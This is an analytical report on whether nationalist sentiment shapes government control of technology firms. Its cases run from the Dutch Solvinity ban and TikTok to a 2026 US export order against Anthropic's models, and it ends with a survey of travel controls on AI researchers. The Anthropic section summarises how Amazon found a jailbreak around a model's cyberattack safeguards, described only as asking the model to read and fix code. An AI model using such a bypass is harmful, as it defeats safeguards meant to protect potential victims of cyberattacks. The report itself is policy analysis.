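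Public anger therefore fails the first test. A later debate in the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, showed that secrecy was part of the plan. A member of the liberal party VVD asked whether Karremans could still have acted in confidence if he had consulted the rest of Europe first, or whether China would have found out too soon. Laurens Dassen, leader of the pro-European party Volt, could hardly imagine that the United States had not been actively involved. Court documents gave him some support, since they showed that American officials had told Dutch officials months earlier that Nexperia's chief executive would probably have to leave if the company wanted to avoid American export restrictions.

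Chinese investors bought the business in 2017, but Techzine notes that the purchase became widely controversial only after the Dutch state stepped in. Security concerns and American pressure are enough to explain the order without public anger. The state did not follow public opinion in this case, and its intervention may well have caused the public's concern.

Karremans suspended the order in November, after China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant and European carmakers warned that they would run out of chips. Dutch officials presumably remembered the consequences of that dispute when they considered Solvinity six months later, though banning an American purchase risked tariffs rather than shortages.

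### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, was once the best-known German hope for a European rival to OpenAI. It later shifted from building ever larger models to making software that helps companies and public bodies use AI. In April 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere took it over, and ministers welcomed the purchase.

No public campaign on the scale of the Dutch one preceded the sale or the ministers' welcome of it, so this case can only serve as a comparison. It shows that a government worried about foreign technology may still welcome a foreign company's purchase of a domestic AI firm with public-sector customers. The ministers had an industrial reason to do so, because the two companies together have a better chance of offering an alternative to the largest American labs than Aleph Alpha had alone.

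The legal argument against Kyndryl might partly apply here, because Cohere has offices and investors in the United States and an American court might claim some power over it. But Canada has not recently threatened European allies with tariffs, and Aleph Alpha does not run a login system that a whole population needs. It is unclear from this case which of these differences matters more.

### European technological sovereignty as a public cause

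Legitimate American companies long had little to fear from European screeners. Techzine observes that, before Donald Trump's re-election, Europeans treated only Russia, China and a few pariah states as unacceptable partners in sensitive government work. Most of the American laws that worried the Dutch petitioners were years old, but trust in the government that could use them had fallen. During the Solvinity case, the Dutch also learned that Microsoft and Meta had passed data about Dutch civil servants to the US House of Representatives, and Aerdts raised the matter with the ambassador.

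The Dutch cabinet already had an agenda for digital autonomy in October 2023, before the cause became popular, and it lobbied the European Commission to put sovereignty requirements into a planned law on cloud computing. The Commission presented that law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, on 3 June 2026 as part of its Tech Sovereignty Package, nine days after the Solvinity ban. The act would create EU-wide sovereignty tiers for cloud services, partly to guard against a foreign "kill switch".

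The Commission must have drafted the package long before the Dutch ban, so neither caused the other. The US order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models came after both, so it can only have strengthened an existing feeling.

Some of the cause's supporters also stand to gain from it. The Dutch Cloud Community, which represents more than a hundred cloud companies in the Netherlands, praised the ban and said it was fully confident that its own industry could host DigiD. CSIS sees the same mixture of motives elsewhere in Europe, where a movement that began with civil liberties has become a debate about national security. France's domestic intelligence agency has ended a decade of work with the American data company Palantir, and a cross-party group of British parliamentarians voted to end a Palantir contract early. These decisions reflect a techno-nationalist preference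 for European suppliers, but also an older fear of surveillance that has little to do with nationality.

### Nationality, visibility and alliances

| Company | Foreign party | How citizens knew the company | Anger before the state acted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvinity | American buyer | Through DigiD, which most of them use | Yes | Ban |
| LINE's operator | South Korean co-owner | Daily use in Japan, national pride in South Korea | Not evident in Japan, strong in South Korea | Naver kept its stake |
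| Nexperia | Chinese owner | Hardly at all | No | Temporary state control |
| Aleph Alpha | Canadian buyer | Mainly from the business press | No comparable campaign | Ministers welcomed the sale |

*For LINE, the state that acted is Japan when it issued its guidance, and South Korea when it pledged to help Naver.*

A company's visibility predicts public anger better than it predicts state intervention. People who depend on Nexperia's chips never see them, yet the Dutch state used its most drastic power in that case. People became angry about DigiD because they could imagine a foreign government reading their files or locking them out. The Korean outcry shows that people can also become angry about a product they don't use if it has become a national symbol.

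The buyer's country mattered to both officials and the public in all four cases, but for different reasons. Officials considered what a foreign state could make the company do. On that basis, they acted against a Chinese owner without any protest and had a lawful reason to refuse an American one. The public reaction depended more on recent politics. Germans in the 2023 survey experiment rated American investors lower even before Trump returned to office, so the Dutch reaction had some precedent.

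A military alliance did not protect Kyndryl, and Japan and South Korea's shared dependence on the United States for defence did not spare Naver from scrutiny. Alliances seem to have affected how governments described their decisions more than the decisions themselves. Aerdts praised American companies in the letter that stopped Kyndryl, and Van der Burg said he expected Washington to understand. Seoul defended Naver but criticised people who blamed Japan too loudly. Governments had a strong interest in making decisions that involved allies look technical, which makes it harder for researchers to find public pressure in official documents.

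These four cases were chosen because they are well known, so they can't establish a rule, and only Aleph Alpha is an AI company. The closest AI parallel to DigiD would be a model that a government had built into the systems of its tax office or hospitals. A foreign bid for the company behind that model could cause the same fears of spying and of the service being shut down, while the sale of a lab that works mostly for businesses might draw as little public opposition as Aleph Alpha's.

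## How much has nationalist feeling shaped American control of technology firms?

American pollsters have often asked about a foreign company while the government was still deciding what to do about it, so the timing of public anger is easier to check in the United States than in China or the Netherlands. Public anger ended an Emirati company's plan to run American ports in 2006. But Congress passed its law against TikTok while support for a ban was falling. In 2026, in the only one of these cases that involves a frontier lab, officials cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models before most Americans had an opinion about it.

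### Oil money and Japanese chips

The United States created CFIUS, its committee for screening foreign investment, in 1975 and strengthened the system in 1988, 2007 and 2018. Each step followed the arrival of a new group of foreign buyers. The evidence about what drove the 1975 and 1988 steps mostly concerns politicians and officials, so public anger may not have driven all four.

After the oil price rise of 1973, oil-exporting countries invested heavily in American shares, bonds and government debt. According to a Treasury memorandum quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2017), the purpose of CFIUS was to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions". Members of Congress may have been passing on their voters' worries, but the memorandum records only the worries of Congress. The committee operated for years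 in relative obscurity.

Japanese companies caused the next alarm. In 1986 Fujitsu agreed to buy most of Fairchild Semiconductor, a pioneer of the chip industry. Officials in the Commerce and Defense departments feared dependence on Japanese chips, although Fairchild already had a foreign owner, the French-controlled Schlumberger. Fujitsu gave up in March 1987. In 1988 Congress passed the Exon-Florio provision, which lets the president block foreign acquisitions that threaten national security, as Jackson (2008) explains in *The Exon-Florio National Security Test for Foreign Investment*.

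Many Americans resented Japan in those years, but politicians staged the best-remembered display of that resentment. In July 1987 members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, because a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could help make quieter submarines. This was politicians signaling to the public, and it had nothing to do with Japanese takeovers. Officials' own fears about chips explain the 1988 law at least as well as public pressure does.

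### Dubai Ports World

Public anger is much better documented in the 2006 dispute over Dubai Ports World. The company, owned by the government of Dubai, moved to buy P&O, a British firm that ran cargo operations at six American ports. CFIUS cleared the purchase in January, and the story reached the national news in mid-February. By the start of March, 66 percent of Americans opposed the deal and 17 percent supported it, according to a Gallup poll described in *Americans Opposed to Ports Sale to Dubai* (Moore, 2006). Among people who followed the news very closely, 63 percent were strongly opposed, compared with 20 percent of those who paid little attention.

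Public support for foreign ownership of port operations depended heavily on the buyer's nationality. In a Gallup poll, 71 percent would allow British companies to own them, 45 percent French companies, 40 percent companies from friendly Arab countries and 31 percent Chinese companies. In a Rasmussen poll quoted by the blogger Benen (2006), only 39 percent knew that the operations were already foreign-owned.

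People's explanations of their opposition are less reliable. In an ABC News/Washington Post poll taken days later, 50 percent of respondents opposed the deal because no foreign company should manage an American port, and only 17 percent because this one was Emirati. Yet 71 percent in the earlier poll accepted a British operator, so unless the two samples were very different, about a fifth of Americans held these contradictory views. Some of them were probably using a general principle to justify discomfort with an Arab buyer. Half of Gallup's respondents said the United States should trust its Arab and Muslim allies less than its other allies, although 69 percent denied that the controversy was mainly about discrimination.

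Small changes in wording could also reverse a result. In mid-March Gallup asked half of a sample about a bill to prevent any foreign-owned company from owning port operations, and 38 percent favoured it. It asked the other half about an equivalent bill to allow only American companies to own them, and 68 percent favoured it. Moore (2006), in *Public Opposes Foreign Companies Owning U.S. Seaport Operations*, suspects that many people misunderstood the double negative in the first version.

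Members of Congress faced elections in November. Fox News' *Most Oppose Port Deal* (2006) reported that the Republicans' lead over the Democrats in public trust to protect the country from terrorism had shrunk from 13 points to 5 since the start of the year, although the war in Iraq was hurting them too. President Bush threatened to veto any bill against the port deal, but on 8 March a House committee with a Republican majority voted 62 to 2 to block the deal. The next day Dubai Ports World said it would give up the American operations.

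The government's security reviewers had already approved the purchase, so it would almost certainly have gone ahead without the outcry. But the outcry came partly from business lobbying. Eller, a Miami port company that worked with P&O and did not want Dubai Ports World as a partner, had lobbied members of Congress before most Americans had heard of the deal.

The law that followed was milder than public opinion. As in 1975, the result was stricter review rather than a ban. Congress did not reserve the ports for American companies, although 68 percent of respondents supported that in the clearer version of Gallup's question. The law wrote CFIUS into statute, required closer scrutiny of buyers owned by foreign governments and gave Congress more information about reviews. The House approved the final version 370 to 45, and Bush signed it in July 2007.

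### Chinese investment and TikTok

The 2018 law, aimed mainly at China, extended reviews to some property deals and to minority investments in sensitive technology. A Defense Department study of Chinese investment in American start-ups had helped persuade lawmakers that the old rules missed these. The House passed its version by 400 votes to 2. Americans already distrusted Chinese buyers, as the experiment by Chilton and colleagues had shown in 2015, but no single purchase set off the law, and there was no campaign comparable to the one against Dubai Ports World. The claim that public anger drove the law is therefore also an assumption, although lawmakers could safely expect voters to approve.

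TikTok was far more familiar to the public than venture capital. In March 2023, when Congress questioned TikTok's chief executive, half of American adults supported a government ban on the app, according to Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (2025). By the summer of 2024, support had fallen to 32 percent, and half of Americans doubted that a ban would happen, according to the South China Morning Post's *TikTok's possible US ban losing support among Americans, Pew survey finds*.

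| Date | Adults who supported a ban | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50% | Congress questioned TikTok's chief executive |
| Autumn 2023 | 38% | No new law |
| April 2024 | – | Law told ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban |
| Summer 2024 | 32% | – |
| January 2025 | – | Supreme Court upheld the law, and Trump postponed enforcement |
| February–March 2025 | 34% | Trump's extension ran until April |
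| January 2026 | – | Investors took over the US business |

*Sources for support: Pew Research Center; South China Morning Post.*

Support for a TikTok ban had already fallen 12 points when Congress voted, so growing public demand can't explain the law. Protest didn't stop it either. In March 2024 TikTok prompted its users to phone their representatives, and a House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 that same day, after a classified briefing. Lawmakers evidently gave more weight to what security officials told them, or to China's general unpopularity, than to public opinion about the app.

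The polls are an imperfect test because Pew asked about a ban, while the law first offered ByteDance the chance to sell TikTok. Some people who opposed a ban would presumably have accepted a sale. Among those who supported a ban in 2025, 83 percent gave data security as a major reason and 75 percent gave Chinese ownership, so about a quarter of all adults both supported a ban and considered Chinese ownership a major reason for it.

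Cues from political leaders may have contributed to the decline in support for a TikTok ban. Donald Trump tried to force a sale of the app in 2020 but turned against a ban in March 2024, and the share of Republicans who saw TikTok as a security threat fell from 70 percent in 2023 to 54 percent in 2025. However, overall support for a ban fell most before Trump changed his mind. A simpler explanation is that more people came to know the app or stopped worrying about it. In 2025, 12 percent of TikTok's users supported a ban, compared with 45 percent of other adults.

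Public feeling may have mattered more after the law passed, when it worked against enforcement. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, and TikTok was unavailable for part of a weekend. Trump, who credited the app with helping him reach young voters, told his officials not to enforce the law and extended the deadline several times. TikTok had more than 170 million American users by the company's count, reported in AFP's *TikTok* (2026), and a shutdown would have turned many people against him.

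The eventual solution was a joint venture, completed in January 2026, in which ByteDance kept a minority stake. The venture is led by the American companies Oracle and Silver Lake and by MGX, an investment firm backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, also in the United Arab Emirates (Lyons-Cunha, 2026, *TikTok Has Dodged the US Ban*). An Emirati state investor thus took a large stake in an app that nearly half the country uses, with far less uproar than the ports dispute caused in 2006.

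### US Steel and Nippon Steel

US Steel makes no AI, but its sale shows how election politics can enter a security review of a purchase by an ally's company. Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed in December 2023 to buy it for about $14 billion. Polls gave little reason to expect opposition. A month earlier, only 39 percent of Americans in Kleinberg's survey saw foreign investment as a threat to national security, and Japan later received the highest score of any country in Kim and Österberg's survey.

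But US Steel is based in Pittsburgh, and Pennsylvania was the largest swing state in the 2024 presidential election. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale and had backed a lower offer from Cleveland-Cliffs, an American company that already employed many of the union's members. Trump promised in January 2024 to block the purchase. In March, nine months before CFIUS finished its review, President Biden said that US Steel should remain American-owned. The committee could not agree and passed the decision to Biden, who prohibited the purchase on 3 January 2025.

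Both candidates seem to have been responding to union leaders and to what they expected Pennsylvanians to think. Opinion near the mills was divided, and some steelworkers and local mayors rallied for the sale because Nippon Steel promised to invest in ageing plants. The union objected as much over jobs and bargaining as over Japanese ownership, so nationalist sentiment is only part of the explanation. Biden's motive is unclear. By January he was leaving office and his party had lost Pennsylvania, so he had no votes left to win. He may have been keeping a promise to the union, or he may have believed that domestic ownership protected the steel supply.

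Trump ordered a new review in April 2025 and approved the purchase in June. Nippon Steel accepted a national security agreement and gave the government a golden share, with a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters. These conditions answered some of the earlier objections, but Nippon Steel had also offered Biden many concessions. The security argument had barely changed in five months, but Trump was now president and no longer needed to win Pennsylvania.

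### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

The order against Anthropic in June 2026 took days rather than months. Anthropic had released its Mythos models only to selected organisations because they were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it launched Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a way around its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and then spoke to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

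The two sides disagree about what happened next. Officials told Axios that they spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat. The letter from Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

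Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, can send these letters without first publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that officials have regularly used them to stop American chip companies from supplying particular customers in China.

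The letter to Anthropic was much broader. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Mythos or Fable to any destination abroad or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text published by Bloomberg and reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). It also covered deemed exports, so Anthropic's foreign employees lost access unless they were permanent residents.

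Lutnick did not say why the order had to cover citizens of friendly countries. He cited two legal provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology. The other deals with exports that could help military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, which makes it an odd basis for a worldwide ban, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

The limits of export law probably explain much of the order's breadth. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when he refused. Export law gives the Commerce Department no power over what Americans use at home, so a ban on all foreigners was the closest it could come to a recall. A ban on Chinese users alone would have achieved little, because Anthropic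 already barred them. The order sorted people by nationality, but that doesn't show that nationalist sentiment motivated officials.

Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. It had a few hours to comply, and Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. It therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

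The letter's legality is doubtful. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and a person who types a question into Fable 5 never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), three official opinions between 2009 and 2014 took the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The government's best counterargument is that a rival can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. But Harvard Law Review notes that the export rules also exclude compiled software from the definition of a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

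### The jailbreak and the fear of foreign spies

Anthropic and the government drew opposite conclusions from the same test. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, agreed that the response was out of proportion. Officials maintained that the bypass gave access to dangerous capabilities, and one source told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had not taken the problem seriously. Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but the government has not published evidence that it was serious.

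Officials were also worried about foreign intelligence. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some in the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it with the company.

An earlier quarrel over who could use Mythos is better documented. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post, whose account Herrera and Nolan summarise, reported that one was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. News reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. A source close to Anthropic said the firm had quickly cut off a telecoms company at the government's request. Even so, the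 National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

That background helps reconcile two accounts of what prompted the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own risk assessment, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet the letter came a day after Jassy's call, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government had known the release date and raised no objection. Most likely, security officials already wanted controls, and the call gave them an opportunity to act.

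On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again and exempted their foreign staff and Anthropic's. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls but kept the option of reimposing them. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent foreign access. This again suggests that nationality had not been the main concern.

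### Did public feeling reach the Anthropic decision?

Nationalist feeling hardly had time to shape American control of Fable 5. The model had been public for three days, and the objections to it came from companies and security agencies. A week after the letter, Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults whom they trusted to judge whether the model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and 56 percent said they didn't know enough about the situation.

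Officials could still have acted because they expected public approval. In the same survey, 81 percent said the federal government should be able to block the release of an AI system that it finds risky. AIPI's *Export Control Toplines* (2026), a poll of likely voters taken on 18 June, found that 67 percent considered keeping powerful AI away from "America's enemies" more important than faster innovation, while 21 percent preferred faster innovation. AIPI campaigns for AI regulation and the question's wording is leading, but the margin is wide. Neither poll shows a demand for action against Anthropic. In February, during the company's separate dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, 47 percent of adults called penalising it government overreach and 29 percent called it necessary for security, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set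 AI Limits* (2026).

That dispute suggests a different motive, hostility to the company itself. The administration had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Sacks had accused the company of fear-mongering. He denied any connection with the June order. The NSA's earlier lobbying supports his denial, but the bad relations may have made officials less patient.

Officials used techno-nationalist language mainly when they restored access. Commenting on the partial clearance, a Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked "to ensure America remains the global leader in AI", and Lutnick used similar words when he lifted the controls. The wish to lead in AI was a reason to return the models to the market as well as to guard them.

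Nationalist sentiment was more clearly a result of the order than a cause of it, and it arose abroad. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug what they control. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the episode a wake-up call, and British members of parliament from more than one party complained of dependence on American labs.

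### The four tests

| | Dubai Ports World | TikTok | US Steel | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did public anger come before the decision? | After official approval, before the company gave up | Yes, but it was fading | Union opposition, little sign of wider anger | No |
| Did officials act as if it mattered? | Yes, Republicans defied their own president | Not in Congress, perhaps in Trump's delays | Both candidates took sides during the review | No |
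| Did similar cases pass quietly? | A British company had run the same ports | Other Chinese apps stayed available | A foreign steelmaker bought the former Bethlehem Steel mills in 2005 | OpenAI limited a new model at the government's request |
| Were other motives enough? | No | Yes, for the law | Doubtful | Yes |

Dubai Ports World passes all four tests, and no other case comes close. It also has the clearest comparison, because a British company had managed the same ports without complaint. The steel comparison is weaker because the 2005 buyer, Mittal, took over mills that had recently been through bankruptcy, and no presidential election was near. The Anthropic comparison suggests a cause other than public opinion, because the government restricted OpenAI's new model with a request instead of an export order, and there was no public campaign against either company.

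How each decision was made may explain more of the differences between cases than the strength of public feeling. Members of Congress had to vote on the ports in public a few months before an election, and in 2024 two presidential candidates were competing for the same steelworkers' votes. An is-informed letter needs no vote, no publication and, as Kessler told Congress, no formal agreement from other departments, so a few officials can act within a day. The TikTok case shows that lawmakers may not follow the polls even in an open vote, but voters cannot object to or applaud a confidential letter until it has taken effect. As long as the government controls frontier labs by such letters, public feeling is more likely to influence how long a restriction lasts than whether officials impose it.

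## How does nationalism affect where AI specialists may work and travel?

China's restrictions on AI specialists mostly stop its own citizens from leaving, while US restrictions limit which foreigners may enter the country and what they may use at work. Officials introduced most of these controls without visible public demand. US visa policy is the main exception, and even there President Trump has gone against some of his own supporters over Chinese students.

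### China's controls, step by step

Chinese officials started by advising leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States, according to a March 2025 Wall Street Journal report cited in AIChief's *China tightens grip on top AI talent*. They reportedly feared that travellers would reveal secrets, or that Washington would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The second fear had become more concrete in 2018, when Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief at American request.

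For some people the advice then became a requirement. According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. The report appeared in May, but Bloomberg later dated the first restrictions to the start of the year, before the Manus founders lost their freedom to travel. Beijing had long held the passports of academics, public employees and managers of state-owned firms. The focus on AI and the extension to private companies were new, according to Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026).

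Chinese officials decide who needs approval to travel abroad by each person's importance to the country, regardless of job title or employer, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Tightens Overseas Travel Rules for AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Two engineers on the same team may therefore face different rules, and neither can tell from a contract who needs approval.

In March 2026 the NDRC summoned Manus founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, to Beijing from their base in Singapore. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The ban was to last as long as the review of Manus's sale to Meta, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition*. In August, days after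 Manus announced its separation from Meta, RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Beijing planned to lift the ban and that Xiao expected to return to Singapore soon. The ban therefore seems to have served both to pressure the founders to undo the sale and to keep their skills in China.

Published rules followed. On 31 July the premier, Li Qiang, issued a regulation on exit and entry, which took effect on 15 September. Most of its 19 articles deal with matters such as travel warnings, visas and immigration agents. Article 4, in the translation by Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets officials ban three groups of citizens from leaving:

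- Immigration authorities can stop people who have served administrative detention for passport fraud or illegal border crossing, for six months to three years.
- A central government department, or a provincial government once an embassy has checked the facts, can stop people who broke the law abroad in ways that endangered national security. The ban lasts six months to three years from their return.
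- The commerce ministry and other central departments can stop people who violate export controls, technology trade rules "or other regulations" in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. Article 4 sets no time limit for this group.

Experts disagree about the third power. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude that officials must first find a violation and cannot ban people merely because of their occupation or employer. *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), by CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises on trade controls, finds a clear legal basis for bans like the one on the Manus founders, with or without a breach of export law. The regulation's text supports Song and Guan's view that a violation is needed, but "other regulations" could include the investment rules the Manus founders were questioned about.

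The third power does not obviously cover the approval lists at Alibaba and DeepSeek, because by Bloomberg's account people are on those lists for what they know. An older and vaguer power in the 2013 exit and entry law may cover them. It already let central departments stop citizens from leaving if they might endanger national security. The new regulation thus gave only part of the existing practice a clearer legal basis. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn only from actual cases how officials use the powers, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

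Article 6 requires officials to give a banned person written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the means of appeal. They may skip the notice if it could affect national security, an exception that could apply to almost any case involving advanced AI. Even with a notice, an appeal is difficult, because under ordinary Chinese administrative law the person must either ask the same ministry to reconsider its decision or sue.

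On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the restrictions now also covered the spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies, and that these relatives needed permission even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Bloomberg's sources expected the government to add more people to the list over time. Executives whose families stay behind have a strong reason to come home, so restricting relatives may matter more than restricting the executives themselves.

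| Control | Who is covered | Who decides | How long | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel approval, from early 2026 | AI staff whom officials consider strategically important | Unnamed "relevant authorities" | No known limit | None known |
| Manus exit ban, March 2026 | Founders and other senior managers | NDRC officials | Until the review ended; plan to lift it reported in August | None known |
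| Article 4, technology violations, 15 September 2026 | Citizens who violate technology rules and may endanger security | Commerce ministry and other central departments | No fixed term | Written notice of the means of appeal, with a security exception |
| Family approval, reported 28 September 2026 | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Unnamed authorities in Beijing | No known limit | None known |

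*Sources: Bloomberg Law; TrendForce; Bloomberg; RTP; Sinocism; InternetUA. Only the Article 4 row rests on a published rule.*

### American rules for foreign staff, students and engineers

The June 2026 letter on Anthropic's models also applied to the lab's own foreign staff, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. For two weeks, a German or Chinese engineer without permanent residence could keep a job at the lab but could not lawfully use its most capable models.

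Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advised other companies to find out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the models, even indirectly. A sales or coding tool might pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model without anyone noticing, which could legally count as a deemed export. An employer that has to track this has a reason to prefer citizens and permanent residents, even if it has nothing against foreigners.

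Visa rules determine who can reach the labs. Carnegie Endowment researchers divide the first Trump administration's measures into security rules aimed at links between Chinese universities and the military, visa limits on all nationalities that hit Chinese applicants hardest, and pandemic travel bans. The main security rule, a May 2020 proclamation that President Biden kept, bars graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military modernisation.

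In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio went further and promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Trump changed direction during trade talks with Beijing, and in August he said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. White House officials said the figure covered two years of visas and continued existing policy. The government had returned to the narrower 2020 rule, but neither statement gave students a reliable basis for planning a five-year doctorate.

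In September 2025, Trump ordered American employers to pay $100,000 with each new application for an H-1B, the visa they use to hire skilled foreigners. He said companies had used the visas to replace Americans with cheaper foreign staff. The order was to lapse after a year unless he extended it, and a federal judge upheld it in December 2025. The immigration agency exempted most people already in the country who were changing from another visa. A company could usually hire a Chinese student finishing a doctorate at Stanford without paying the fee, but not an engineer recruited directly from Beijing. A frontier lab can afford $100,000 for a researcher it badly wants, but a university or a small start-up often can't.

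### Taiwan's chip engineers

Taiwan's restrictions on its specialists are meant to protect its chip industry, so they are only an analogy for AI. In 2021 its labour ministry told recruitment companies to stop advertising jobs in mainland China, and chip jobs were its main concern. A 2022 reform made stealing key national technologies for a foreign power punishable by up to 12 years in prison. It also required people who work on such technologies with substantial government funding to get approval before visiting the mainland.

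Unlike the approvals at Alibaba and DeepSeek, the Taiwanese rule has a published trigger, public spending on listed technologies, so engineers can tell in advance whether it applies to them. It covers only travel to mainland China, whose government claims Taiwan. In March 2025, Taiwanese investigators said they were looking into 11 Chinese companies suspected of poaching engineers.

### How the two sides' rules combine

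A Chinese-born researcher can fall under both countries' rules at once. If a woman from Chengdu finishes a doctorate in the United States and joins a lab in California, an order like the June letter could cut her off from the models she works on until she gets permanent residence. American law caps each country's share of employment-based green cards by place of birth, and Chinese-born applicants often wait years longer than Europeans do.

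If she visits her parents, she may wait months for a new American visa. In China, officials could use the second power in Article 4 if they decided that her conduct abroad had broken the law and harmed national security. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, stresses that embassies and provincial governments would make that judgement. If she moves back to China and becomes prominent there, she may need permission to leave again, and her husband may eventually need it too.

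Patriotic expectations reinforce the Chinese rules. Xi Jinping told scientists in 2020 that science has no borders but scientists have a motherland, and online critics accused Manus of "running away" when it moved to Singapore. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that many people in Silicon Valley fear Chinese colleagues will pass secrets to Beijing. Chinese citizens working as engineers in California are subject to the American rules because of their citizenship, which the Chinese critics think obliges them to return home.

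In a 2021 survey, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the American government had racially profiled them. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) cites that figure and notes that prosecutors' cases against several Chinese researchers collapsed.

Chinese and American measures also give the other government a reason to act. Chinese officials cited the risk of detention abroad when they advised against travel. American investment restrictions helped push Manus out of China, and that move led China to bar its founders from leaving the country. Two Chinese regulations widened the use of exit bans in April 2026, and the advocacy group Safeguard Defenders describes them as partly a reaction to foreign efforts to decouple from China.

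*The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes Li, an analyst at Singapore's RSIS, who expects elite researchers to keep moving while students, mid-career engineers and young founders find it harder to do so. The Chinese lists target the elite, which suggests the opposite for China. In either case, people who can't meet stop passing on practical know-how that never appears in papers, and safety researchers lose contact too.

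### Where the researchers are

Studies usually treat the country where researchers earned their first degree as their origin, which only roughly matches birthplace. Sheehan and Zhuang studied 675 researchers whose papers were accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that 29 percent were of Chinese origin and 20 percent of American origin. A later study in the same series found that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

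Most researchers of Chinese origin who had already settled in the United States stayed. Of the 100 in the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions, 87 still did by late 2025, while ten worked in China and three elsewhere. The ten included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, so even a few departures can matter a great deal.

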